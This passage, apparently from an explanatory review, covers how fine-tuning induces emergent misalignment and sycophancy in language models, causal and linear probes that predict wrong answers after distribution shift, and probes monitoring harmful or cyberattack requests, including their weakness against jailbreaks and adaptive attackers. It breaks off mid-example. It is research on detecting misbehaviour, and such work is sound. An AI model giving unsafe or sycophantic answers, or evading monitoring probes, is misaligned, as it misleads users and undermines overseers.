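The rate of false alarms was low partly because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from a data set that made them easy to recognise as safe. This data set, one of three, contained number sequences with sinister associations. It didn't cause misalignment in any of these models and hardly moved their activations. A further data set had a harmless and a harmful version. The harmless version also moved the activations substantially, though the pattern across all seven traits still distinguished the two. Nghiem and colleagues warn that the method may need recalibrating for a different kind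 of model or training. For instance, when they updated all the weights instead of just a small added set, the movement reached its full size within ten steps and no longer tracked how far the misalignment had progressed.

Other results from 2026 suggest that the link between these directions and misbehaviour is not fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Drake and Eberstadt's finding that, in a model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning on insecure code activated the misaligned persona when it trained a small set of added weights, but not when it trained all the weights. The paper also describes an experiment in which steering a model away from the persona direction throughout training raised misalignment from about 24 to 51 per cent, whereas steering in a random direction lowered it. The experiment used one model with seven billion parameters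 and a single seed for each condition, so the result may not replicate. It is still surprising, because concept ablation fine-tuning had reduced misalignment by removing unwanted directions.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports a broader test of the geometry of traits. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of one model, each on a different trait, and measured the direction in which each copy's activations moved. About half of each movement was shared by all the copies. After the researchers removed this shared part, the directions for traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those for random pairs. Grouping the traits by activations only partly matched grouping them by behaviour. Predictions from these directions about which traits would rise or fall together would therefore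 often have been wrong.

### Cheaper ways to see it coming

Ordinary testing during fine-tuning works well against the same problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests on copies of a model saved every few steps, measuring both the skill being taught and misalignment. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the skill before the misalignment appeared. A developer could therefore stop early and keep most of the benefit, without analysing any activations. This works only if the misalignment questions cover the behaviour that matters.

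Behaviour on the fine-tuning task can even predict behaviour elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. If $p_{ID}$ is the rate on the training subject and $p_{OOD}$ the rate on another, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{OOD}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{ID})$$

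where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. With $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 16 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the other would rise to 34.

For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90 per cent of the variation. When the researchers left a model out and predicted its rates from the others, the line typically explained 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy but only 67 per cent for unsafe answers. On one pair, OLMo-3-7B had a far shallower slope than the other models. The method also needs earlier models' results on the second subject, so it can't predict failures on a subject that nobody has tested.

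The line changes when fine-tuning alters only part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues trained just three layers at a time and found that unsafe behaviour spread less when those layers were near the output. For spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Someone who used the line for fully fine-tuned models on a model changed only in its last layers could therefore overestimate how much unsafe do-it-yourself advice it would give. To avoid this, they would need to know which layers the developer trained, which is recorded in the training settings.

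## Can internal signals tell which individual answers are wrong after a shift?

The lines that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted predict how often a model will misbehave on another subject, but not in which answers. A network that makes more mistakes after a shift could still be useful if warnings about individual answers were reliable enough for people to catch many of those mistakes.

The usual warning sign is low confidence, meaning that the network assigns a low probability to its own answer. For a language model's longer replies, researchers average the log probabilities of the tokens it produced. Confidence takes almost no extra computation to measure, but it often predicts accuracy less well when the inputs change. Another option is to train a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the probe may learn features that correlate with mistakes only in its training data.

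Huang and colleagues predict whether an answer is wrong from the internal features that produce it. Many other features correlate with right answers on familiar inputs, but those correlations may not hold after a shift. If the model still solves the problem in the same way, however, it must still use the features that produce the answer.

### Finding a variable in the activations

The method starts with an algorithm that the model might be using. One task asks whether an item's price $q$ lies between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$. The algorithm makes two checks and combines them:

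$$P = [\,l < q\,], \qquad Q = [\,q < u\,], \qquad \text{answer} = P \text{ and } Q$$

If an item costs 7.25 dollars and the range is 5.50 to 9.00, both checks are true and the answer is yes. Earlier interpretability research had proposed and tested this algorithm, so Huang and colleagues didn't have to discover it.

They use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model stores $P$ and $Q$. Like activation patching, DAS copies part of the model's internal state from one run (the source) into another (the base). Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare this to debugging. A programmer pauses a program on two different inputs, copies one variable's value from one run to the other and lets the program continue, to see whether that variable controls the output.

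A network has no named variables, and a property such as "above the lower bound" is usually spread over many units. DAS therefore copies only the part of the activations that lies along a few chosen directions. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $R$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the base run continues from

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}\big(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}\big)$$

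Suppose each run has only two activations, with $\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} = (1, 5)$, and there is one direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The difference between the runs is $(0, 5)$, which has a component of 4 along this direction. Adding 4 times the direction to the base activations gives $(3.4, 3.2)$. The new activations match the source along the direction and the base at right angles to it.

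The algorithm predicts what each swap should do. If the base prompt has an item at 3 dollars and a range of 5 to 9, $P$ is false, $Q$ is true and the answer is no. Changing $P$ to true should change the answer to yes. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ to make the predicted answers as likely as possible. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. They then measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that have the predicted effect:

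$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{\text{cf}}\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer after swap $i$, $y_i^{\text{cf}}$ is the answer the algorithm predicts, and the bracket equals 1 if they agree and 0 if not. In the price task, interventions worked best in layers 8 to 10 for the lower-bound check and layers 11 and 12 for the upper-bound check, in both cases where the model processes the whole-number part of the item's price.

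A high IIA shows that the chosen directions can control the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model normally stores the variable there. Campos and colleagues point out that a swap can act through pathways the model doesn't ordinarily use. The directions also may not be unique, just as Méloux and colleagues found that explanations of XOR networks were not unique.

### Checking one unfamiliar prompt

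Suppose the model answers yes when the question about the 7.25 item uses a different currency symbol. If it used the algorithm, both checks must have come out true. Counterfactual simulation tests this by using the new prompt as the source and familiar prompts as bases. The researchers copy the lower-bound component from the new run into the run with the 3-dollar item, which should change that answer from no to yes. They repeat this with other familiar prompts. For the upper-bound check, they use items that are too expensive, such as a 12-dollar item with a range of 5 to 9.

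The score is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer. If nine out of ten familiar prompts switch, the new prompt scores 0.9, and its answer is probably right. If only four switch, the model may have produced its "yes" in some other way, so the answer should be checked. The model seems to shorten the textbook procedure by answering no as soon as the lower-bound check fails, without checking the upper bound.

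Value probing is cheaper because it doesn't run the model again. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the located directions, using only familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If $\mathbf{v}(x)$ is the component of a new prompt's activations along those directions and $p_i$ is the probability the classifier gives to value $i$, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_i \; p_i\big(\mathbf{v}(x)\big)$$

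A prompt scores 0.98 if the classifier assigns "true" a probability of 0.98, and close to 0.5 if the prompt falls between "true" and "false".

Both methods can miss an error when the variable has a clear but wrong value. Suppose the new symbol leads the model to clearly represent 7.25 as below 5.50, so it answers no. Copying that component into familiar prompts would reliably change their answers from yes to no, just as the model's own answer implies. The value probe's confidence would be equally high. In a task about names, Huang and colleagues allow the value to come from either the prompt or the model's answer. Catching this kind of error requires the correct value from the prompt, and working that out amounts to solving the problem.

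### Results on ten shifts

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Besides the price task, the model had to find the one name in a sentence that isn't repeated, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and pretend not to know Harry Potter when asked to identify passages from the books. For each task, the researchers made two changes that left the problem the same, such as rewording the instructions or adding typing errors. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

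An ordinary probe did very well on familiar prompts. It was trained at the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones, and in the price task it had an AUC-ROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. After the shifts, counterfactual simulation usually scored higher than the probe. The table gives the AUC-ROC for each shift, with the best of four versions of the confidence score.

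| Task and shift | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Prices, typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Names, reworded prompt | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.815 |
| Cities, prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
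| Exam questions, new option labels | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| Exam questions, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten shifts. Confidence beat it on longer Harry Potter passages, and the ordinary probe beat it slightly on exam questions with new option labels. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, by which they mean percentage points. Counterfactual simulation averages about 0.86 over the ten shifts, and the best single alternative, one version of confidence, averages about 0.72. Picking the best alternative separately for each shift would give an average of about 0.80. That would require seeing the results first, but it shows that part of the gain comes from not having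 to choose a method for each shift. For instance, the version of confidence that did best on longer Harry Potter passages was worse than guessing on the reworded prompt.

The choice of shifts probably favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues deliberately selected changes that lower the model's accuracy, and as accuracy falls, confidence becomes worse at predicting which answers are wrong. They showed this on the city task by putting two worked examples from a single country before each question. When the examples were Vietnamese cities, a mild shift, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and the best version of confidence scored 0.933, against 0.932 for counterfactual simulation, which takes far more computation. With cities in Suriname, accuracy was 72 per cent and confidence fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. Confidence scored higher than counterfactual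 simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages, where accuracy had fallen only from 97 to 96 per cent.

Balanced test sets make the scores easy to compare, but they don't show how many false alarms a user would get. With the new currency symbol, the model still answered 91 per cent of price questions correctly. A detector with an AUC-ROC of 0.856 could catch 80 per cent of wrong answers while flagging 25 per cent of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and about 228 of the 910 right ones, so about three in four warnings would be false. It could still be useful, since a person would find most of the mistakes by checking about 300 answers instead of 1,000.

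### Where knowing the algorithm helps

The gains were largest on tasks whose algorithm researchers know in detail. In the name task, the model works out whether the first or second person's name isn't repeated, then produces that name. Changing the names to those of Chinese poets leaves this step intact, and whether the model has carried it out predicts almost perfectly whether the answer is right.

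For exam questions, the known mechanism covers only the multiple-choice format. The questions range from international law to abstract algebra, and their only common element is that the model selects the position of one option. If the model recalls a treaty incorrectly and firmly selects option B as a result, the answer is wrong even though the mechanism works as usual. Counterfactual simulation can therefore detect when a distracting fifth option has disturbed the selection, but it reveals much less about gaps in the model's knowledge.

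The price and name tasks are also the easiest to check by other means. Anyone who can write down the algorithm can write a short program that gives the right answer, as long as the program can extract the numbers or names from the prompt. The results are therefore better evidence that features with a causal role remain informative after a shift than that the method is useful in practice. Huang and colleagues suggest that partial mechanisms may be enough for applications such as choosing which benchmark questions people should check first.

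DAS also needs pairs of prompts for which the algorithm predicts the result of a swap, and researchers have to search for the best layer and token. Counterfactual simulation needs a separate run of the model for every familiar prompt it uses. Huang and colleagues did not try the method on a model with 70 billion parameters because of the computation required. However, the method needs no examples of wrong answers, which can be rare and expensive to collect.

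The method's main limitation is that it needs the unfamiliar prompt itself. It can monitor answers during use, but it can't show before deployment that a new currency symbol will cause trouble. Measuring IIA on familiar prompts doesn't solve this problem. IIA generally rose with AUC-ROC on familiar data, but only up to a point. Some early-layer representations controlled the answer almost perfectly and were still poor guides to correctness after a shift, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

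### A second test, on computer code

Campos and colleagues tried both methods on a problem without a known algorithm. They asked two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, whether a program correctly solved a task, then tried to predict whether the model's yes or no was right. Their causal model contained a single variable, the language model's internal verdict on the program. They trained the predictors on programs in one programming language and tested them on programs in another, using Python, C++ and Java. They also trained on one collection of problems and tested on another.

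With Qwen3-Coder, value probing was the most robust method when the language changed. Its AUC-ROC was 0.09 higher than that of confidence and 0.04 higher on average than that of the best method that ignored causal roles. These gains are much smaller than those in the name and price tasks, as one would expect if knowing the algorithm accounts for much of the advantage. No method stood out on gpt-oss, and none reliably predicted either model's errors when the collection of problems changed.

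The successful method also differed. Across Huang and colleagues' ten shifts, value probing averaged about 0.75 and was usually weaker than counterfactual simulation. In the code experiments, the gain came from the located directions, and the swaps added nothing. If that holds elsewhere, a developer could get most of the benefit without the extra runs.

Campos and colleagues also predicted whether the program itself was correct, and these predictions carried over better from one collection to the other. But the predictors worked largely by detecting problems that the model tends to fail. Given several attempts at the same problem, they had limited ability to pick out the correct one. A signal can therefore score well on average by measuring how hard a question is, while containing little information about the particular answer.

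### Do readable features survive a shift better?

DAS finds directions that have a known effect on the answer, but people can't necessarily interpret them. In the name task, the variable it locates occupies 256 dimensions, and nobody has to describe what each one responds to. A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features that people can often describe, but there is no guarantee about how the model uses them. Several teams have tested whether these interpretable features are also robust to a shift, though their probes detect properties of a text rather than errors in an answer.

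There was good reason to expect readable features to do better. An ordinary linear probe puts some weight on thousands of activations, so it can pick up many faint spurious features. A probe that uses only a few recognisable concepts can pick up fewer of them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or text written by an AI. For the SAE probes, they selected the features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them. When they added SAE probes to a set of five standard methods and chose the best on validation data, test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when there was little training data or the classes were very unequal in size, and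 they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues also built shifted test sets for eight of the tasks. They translated some texts into other languages, altered the spelling of names, and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression trained on the ordinary activations.

In one failure, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the dictionary had a feature that a language model described as mentions of living rooms or parlours. This feature alone had an AUC-ROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was less active in all of them than in English, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description was correct for the English text that people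 had examined, but it didn't show that the feature depended on the language.

Kantamneni and colleagues then asked a language model to rank the eight features in this probe by how relevant their descriptions sounded, and to mark down any that seemed spurious. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC-ROC on French text by 0.024. The same procedure improved the result by 0.052 on one other task and didn't help on a third. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant features that stopped working, not from spurious ones that a person could have removed. The lowest-ranked feature, whose description mentioned laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC-ROC on the French text, though at 0.648 it was only slightly higher than that of the living-room feature.

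### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task with more practical importance. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests whose answers would help someone do harm. The shifted test used new collections of requests, new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful text.

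A linear probe on the ordinary activations had an almost perfect AUC-ROC of 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes on a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature didn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

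To test how much useful information the autoencoder lost, the team also trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the activations. This lowered the AUC-ROC by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.04 to 0.05 on shifted data, so the information missing from the reconstructions mattered much more on unfamiliar requests.

Smith and colleagues don't know which of three explanations is right. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, or it may represent spurious features just as well as genuine ones. In that last case, limiting a probe to a few features would not make it more likely to use the genuine ones.

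The comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs, because inspecting their features also helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best features at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws in data. When they ran an ordinary probe for AI-written text over millions of tokens, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts in the data usually ended with a full stop.

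Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that such evaluations may underrate SAE probes because they mostly used clean labels and involved little distribution shift. That fairly describes most of the 113 tasks. But both teams also ran tests with a deliberate shift, and SAE probes generally did worse than ordinary probes on those tests. Nine shifted tests are a small sample, and better dictionaries may change the result.

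### Causal role and readability

These negative results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because how easy a feature is to describe is separate from whether it affects the model's output. The living-room feature is easy to describe, but Kantamneni and colleagues selected it because its activation differed between two groups of texts, not because it affected the model's behavior. DAS instead selects directions because changing them changes the model's answer.

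One comparison by Huang and colleagues separates the effect of causal location from that of readability fairly well. They trained the same kind of opaque probe, with the same labels, at different places in the model. On the six shifts in the price, name and city tasks, probes at the located causal variables averaged about 0.81, and probes at the last token of the prompt averaged about 0.70. Neither kind is readable, so the causal location must explain the difference. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is itself at the last token, and the two probes performed almost identically.

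However, a signal doesn't need a causal role to be robust. The linear probe for harmful requests still worked on new jailbreaks, though no one had tested whether the model uses the probe's direction. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) also found that attention patterns could predict OOD behaviour without any intervention, and Li and colleagues later confirmed this with more networks. Diverse training data may partly substitute for a causal analysis. The harmful-request probe was trained on four kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of harmless disguise, so a feature tied to just one of them would have been of little use.

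### Predicting success before the model answers

A probe can also read the activations after the model has processed a question but before it begins to reply. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes on mathematics and coding problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted whether an answer would be correct with an AUC-ROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words in the question. The margin was smaller for coding, where the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.91 and the word-based classifier 0.86.

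Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict success for each of five model configurations, then sent each problem to the configuration with the best balance between predicted chance of success and cost. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this matched the best configuration's accuracy of 92 per cent at about 70 per cent lower cost.

The signal became weaker when the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons before answering. Between the low and high settings, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, but the linear probe's AUC-ROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The researchers trained new probes for each setting, so the drop wasn't caused by applying a probe to a setting it wasn't trained on. With longer reasoning, the outcome may depend more on what happens during the reasoning, which the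 earlier activations can't fully reflect. A small neural network used as a probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information was still present in a form less accessible to the linear probe. But the small network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the rate of success over repeated attempts.

For one set of competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues had records of how difficult human students found each question. A probe could predict this human difficulty from the model's activations more accurately than it could predict the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64. Difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model diverged further as the model reasoned more. A probe that had learned what people find hard would therefore predict a model's errors less accurately as models improve at those problems.

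Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code, so their results are evidence only about familiar kinds of problem. As with the predictions about whether a program was correct, a probe could succeed largely by recognising difficult types of question, and it would then have no obvious way to judge a type it had never seen.

### Probes in a deployed system

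In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts worked badly on very long ones, a shift that occurs in real use. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so the team looked for a probe that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

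Part of the problem is how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. Suppose 20 tokens in a prompt describe an attack and score 10 each, and all the others score 0. The average is 2 if the prompt has 100 tokens but only 0.02 if it has 10,000, so the same attack could fall below the threshold. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead takes the highest score for each of several learned directions $\mathbf{v}_h$ and adds these up:

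$$f(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; \mathbf{v}_h^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_j$ is a transformed version of the activations at token $j$. Extra harmless text no longer dilutes the score. Another version averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so it depends less on any single token.

These changes dealt with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other shifts. The best ones then performed about as well as a full language model judging each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system passed requests to the language model only when the probe was uncertain, which happened about 8 per cent of the time. It had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes informed by this work in Gemini.

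Kramár and colleagues made these improvements without needing to understand how Gemini represents cyberattacks. They identified the shifts that mattered in use, built tests for them and changed the probe until it passed. They acknowledge that this did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. Such attackers keep creating new shifts, so a fixed collection of tests can't cover them all.

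## Can internal measures rank models by how well they will cope with a shift?

The Gemini probes monitor a model that people already use. A hospital that has trained ten retinal classifiers must choose one before the new camera arrives, so it needs to rank whole networks. The easiest way is to rank them by held-out accuracy. An internal measure is worth computing only if it ranks the networks better, so we first need to know how well held-out accuracy ranks them.

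### How far held-out accuracy goes

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They scored each one on data like its training data and on shifted data. For many shifts the two scores fell close to a straight line, once the researchers had converted both with $\Phi^{-1}$, the same conversion to the normal curve that Mukherjee and colleagues used for rates of bad advice:

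$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}) + b$$

One shift was from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to CIFAR-10.2, a new test set that other researchers assembled in the same way. The line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation among 1,060 classifiers. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4 per cent. Changing the size of a model, the length of training or the amount of data moved a classifier along the line but not away from it.

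Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple mathematical model with two classes, each a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the slope $a$ is then close to $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy should fall to about 88 per cent, and one with 80 per cent to about 72 per cent.

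The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. Reliance on a spurious feature violates that assumption, because the shift changes the feature the classifier uses. Held-out accuracy ranks network A above network B, but when $s$ became uninformative, A fell from 98 to 50 per cent while B stayed at 90.

Something similar happens with real data. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, and the task is to detect whether an image contains tumour. Classifiers that scored 95 per cent on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent at a new hospital. The line also fitted poorly when Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, explaining only 44 per cent of the variation. It explained 93 per cent when the noise had the same statistical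 structure as the photographs.

Pretraining can also move networks to a different line. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. On satellite images, both groups followed the same line. The hospital can't tell from its held-out photographs which of these cases a new camera will resemble.

### Agreement and confidence

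It may be able to tell from unlabelled photographs. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often two networks $h$ and $h'$ give the same answer:

$$\text{Agr}(h, h') = \text{share of inputs } x \text{ with } h(x) = h'(x)$$

A developer can measure how often pairs of neural networks agree without knowing the right answers. Whenever the networks' accuracy on new inputs, plotted against their held-out accuracy, fell on a line, agreement between pairs did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore run a set of networks on the new inputs, fit the agreement line, and use it to estimate each network's accuracy on those inputs from its held-out accuracy.

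For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. This line predicts that a network with 95 per cent accuracy on clear images will score about 88.3 per cent in fog. The true accuracy line had a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, which gives 87.4 per cent. Baek and colleagues' method had an average error of at most 2 percentage points on data sets where the pattern held.

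Developers can also get some warning of when the method will fail. On Camelyon17, the lines explained only 26 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 23 per cent of the variation in agreement. A developer who saw such scattered agreement would know not to trust held-out accuracy there. It is unclear why the two lines match when the method works. They didn't match for random forests or other older methods, although the accuracies of those methods also fell on lines.

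An agreement line adds little to the ranking of networks, though, because a rising line preserves order and so ranks them just as held-out accuracy does. It is useful for estimating how far accuracy will fall and for showing when the ranking is unreliable.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs only one network. If $s(x)$ is the network's confidence on input $x$, the developer first chooses a threshold $t$ so that

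$$\text{share of held-out inputs with } s(x) > t \;=\; \text{held-out accuracy}$$

The estimated accuracy in the new setting is the share of new inputs with $s(x) > t$. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of held-out photographs, and its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 90 per cent of the held-out set, so $t = 0.7$. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 75 per cent of the new clinic's photographs, the estimated accuracy there is 75 per cent.

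Estimating a model's accuracy from its confidence works if the two fall together. A skin lesion classifier that relies on ink may be just as confident when the ink surrounds a harmless mole. At a clinic that marks every lesion, its estimated accuracy would stay high while its real accuracy dropped.

### How deep the circuit goes

Such measures use only a network's outputs, so in *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined circuits instead. They studied vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, and developed two scores.

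The first, Dependency Depth Bias, is for choosing between networks before deployment. According to Papernotes' *Inside-Out*, an unofficial summary of the work, the researchers estimate how strongly each component of the network influences later components, add up these influences for each pair of layers, and compare the totals for deep and shallow layers. Early layers tend to detect edges and textures, which differ greatly between a photograph and a sketch, so a network that depends more on its deep layers might generalise better. The score doesn't require labels, but Peng and colleagues designed it for cases where unlabelled images from the new setting are available, so it isn't strictly a forecast.

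The second, the Circuit Shift Score, is for one network after deployment. It measures how much the network's circuit changes between familiar and new inputs. If $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ list the strengths of all the connections in the two cases, one version of the distance is

$$d_{\text{cosine}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{e}_1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_2}{\|\mathbf{e}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_2\|}$$

Another version keeps only the strongest connections, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and measures their overlap:

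$$d_{\text{Jaccard}} = 1 - \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If two circuits have four connections each and share two of them, there are six different connections in total and the distance is $1 - 2/6$, or about 0.67. To decide how large a distance should raise an alarm, Peng and colleagues calibrate the score on images artificially altered to look, for example, foggy, blurred or cartoon-like. The score ranks new data sets by how badly one network will do on them, but it doesn't rank networks.

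Peng and colleagues report that the two scores correlated better with OOD performance than existing measures did, by an average of 13.4 and 34.1 per cent. The supplement to *Inside-Out* allows a closer comparison with held-out accuracy on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of subject, such as dogs and guitars. The researchers trained networks on one style and tested them on another, for 12 shifts in all. Over these shifts, the rank correlation with OOD accuracy averaged 0.90 for the best-known version of Dependency Depth Bias and 0.88 for held-out accuracy.

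The circuit score beat held-out accuracy on ten of the 12 shifts, so its advantage looks real, but it would rarely change which network a developer picks. The advantage was clearer when a straight line was fitted to the results. The circuit score explained 86 per cent of the variation on average, compared with 77 per cent for held-out accuracy. The closer fit would help someone who wanted to estimate a network's accuracy under a shift and had some labelled results to fit the line.

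Both correlations are partly due to the mixture of networks. Those trained from random weights averaged 48 per cent accuracy on familiar PACS images and 20 per cent on the other styles, while those pretrained on ImageNet or as part of CLIP averaged over 90 per cent and about 66 to 70 per cent, respectively. Any measure that separates these two groups will get a respectable rank correlation, even if it badly orders the pretrained networks, which are the ones a developer is usually choosing among.

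### Comparing circuits class by class

A newer measure needs no images from the new setting. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, start from the idea that a robust network should recognise a dog in roughly the same way in a photograph and a painting. They call each style a domain. To predict performance on sketches, they train the network on the other three domains and compare its circuits across those three.

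They take a network pretrained on ImageNet and freeze its weights. They then insert small trainable layers, called adapters, at a few places near the output, and train these together with a new final layer. To find the circuit for class $k$ in one domain, they switch off each adapter unit $u$ in turn and measure how much the score for the correct class falls:

$$\Delta_u(k) = \text{average of } \big[\,\hat{y}_k(x) - \hat{y}_k(x \mid do(u = 0))\,\big]$$

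In each layer, they keep the 30 units with the largest effects, positive or negative. Then they switch off each of these again and record how the chosen units in the next layer respond, which gives the connections. They treat attention heads in vision transformers the same way.

Each circuit is now a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. To compare two graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$, they use a graph kernel, a function $K$ that counts the patterns two graphs have in common. Their preferred one counts small tree-shaped patterns. Since larger graphs contain more patterns of every kind, they rescale the count:

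$$\kappa(G_1, G_2) = \frac{K(G_1, G_2)}{\sqrt{K(G_1, G_1)\,K(G_2, G_2)}}$$

If two circuits score 6 together, and 9 and 16 when compared with themselves, their similarity is $6/12 = 0.5$. Identical circuits score 1.

For two domains, the researchers put all these similarities in a table $S$. The entry $S_{ij}$ compares the circuit for class $i$ in the first domain with the circuit for class $j$ in the second. With $c$ classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of everything else:

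$$\text{CAS} = \frac{S_{11} + S_{22} + \dots + S_{cc}}{c} \;-\; \frac{\text{sum of all other entries of } S}{c^2 - c}$$

Suppose there are only two classes, dogs and horses, and that two networks give these tables, with photographs as rows and paintings as columns:

$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.7 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

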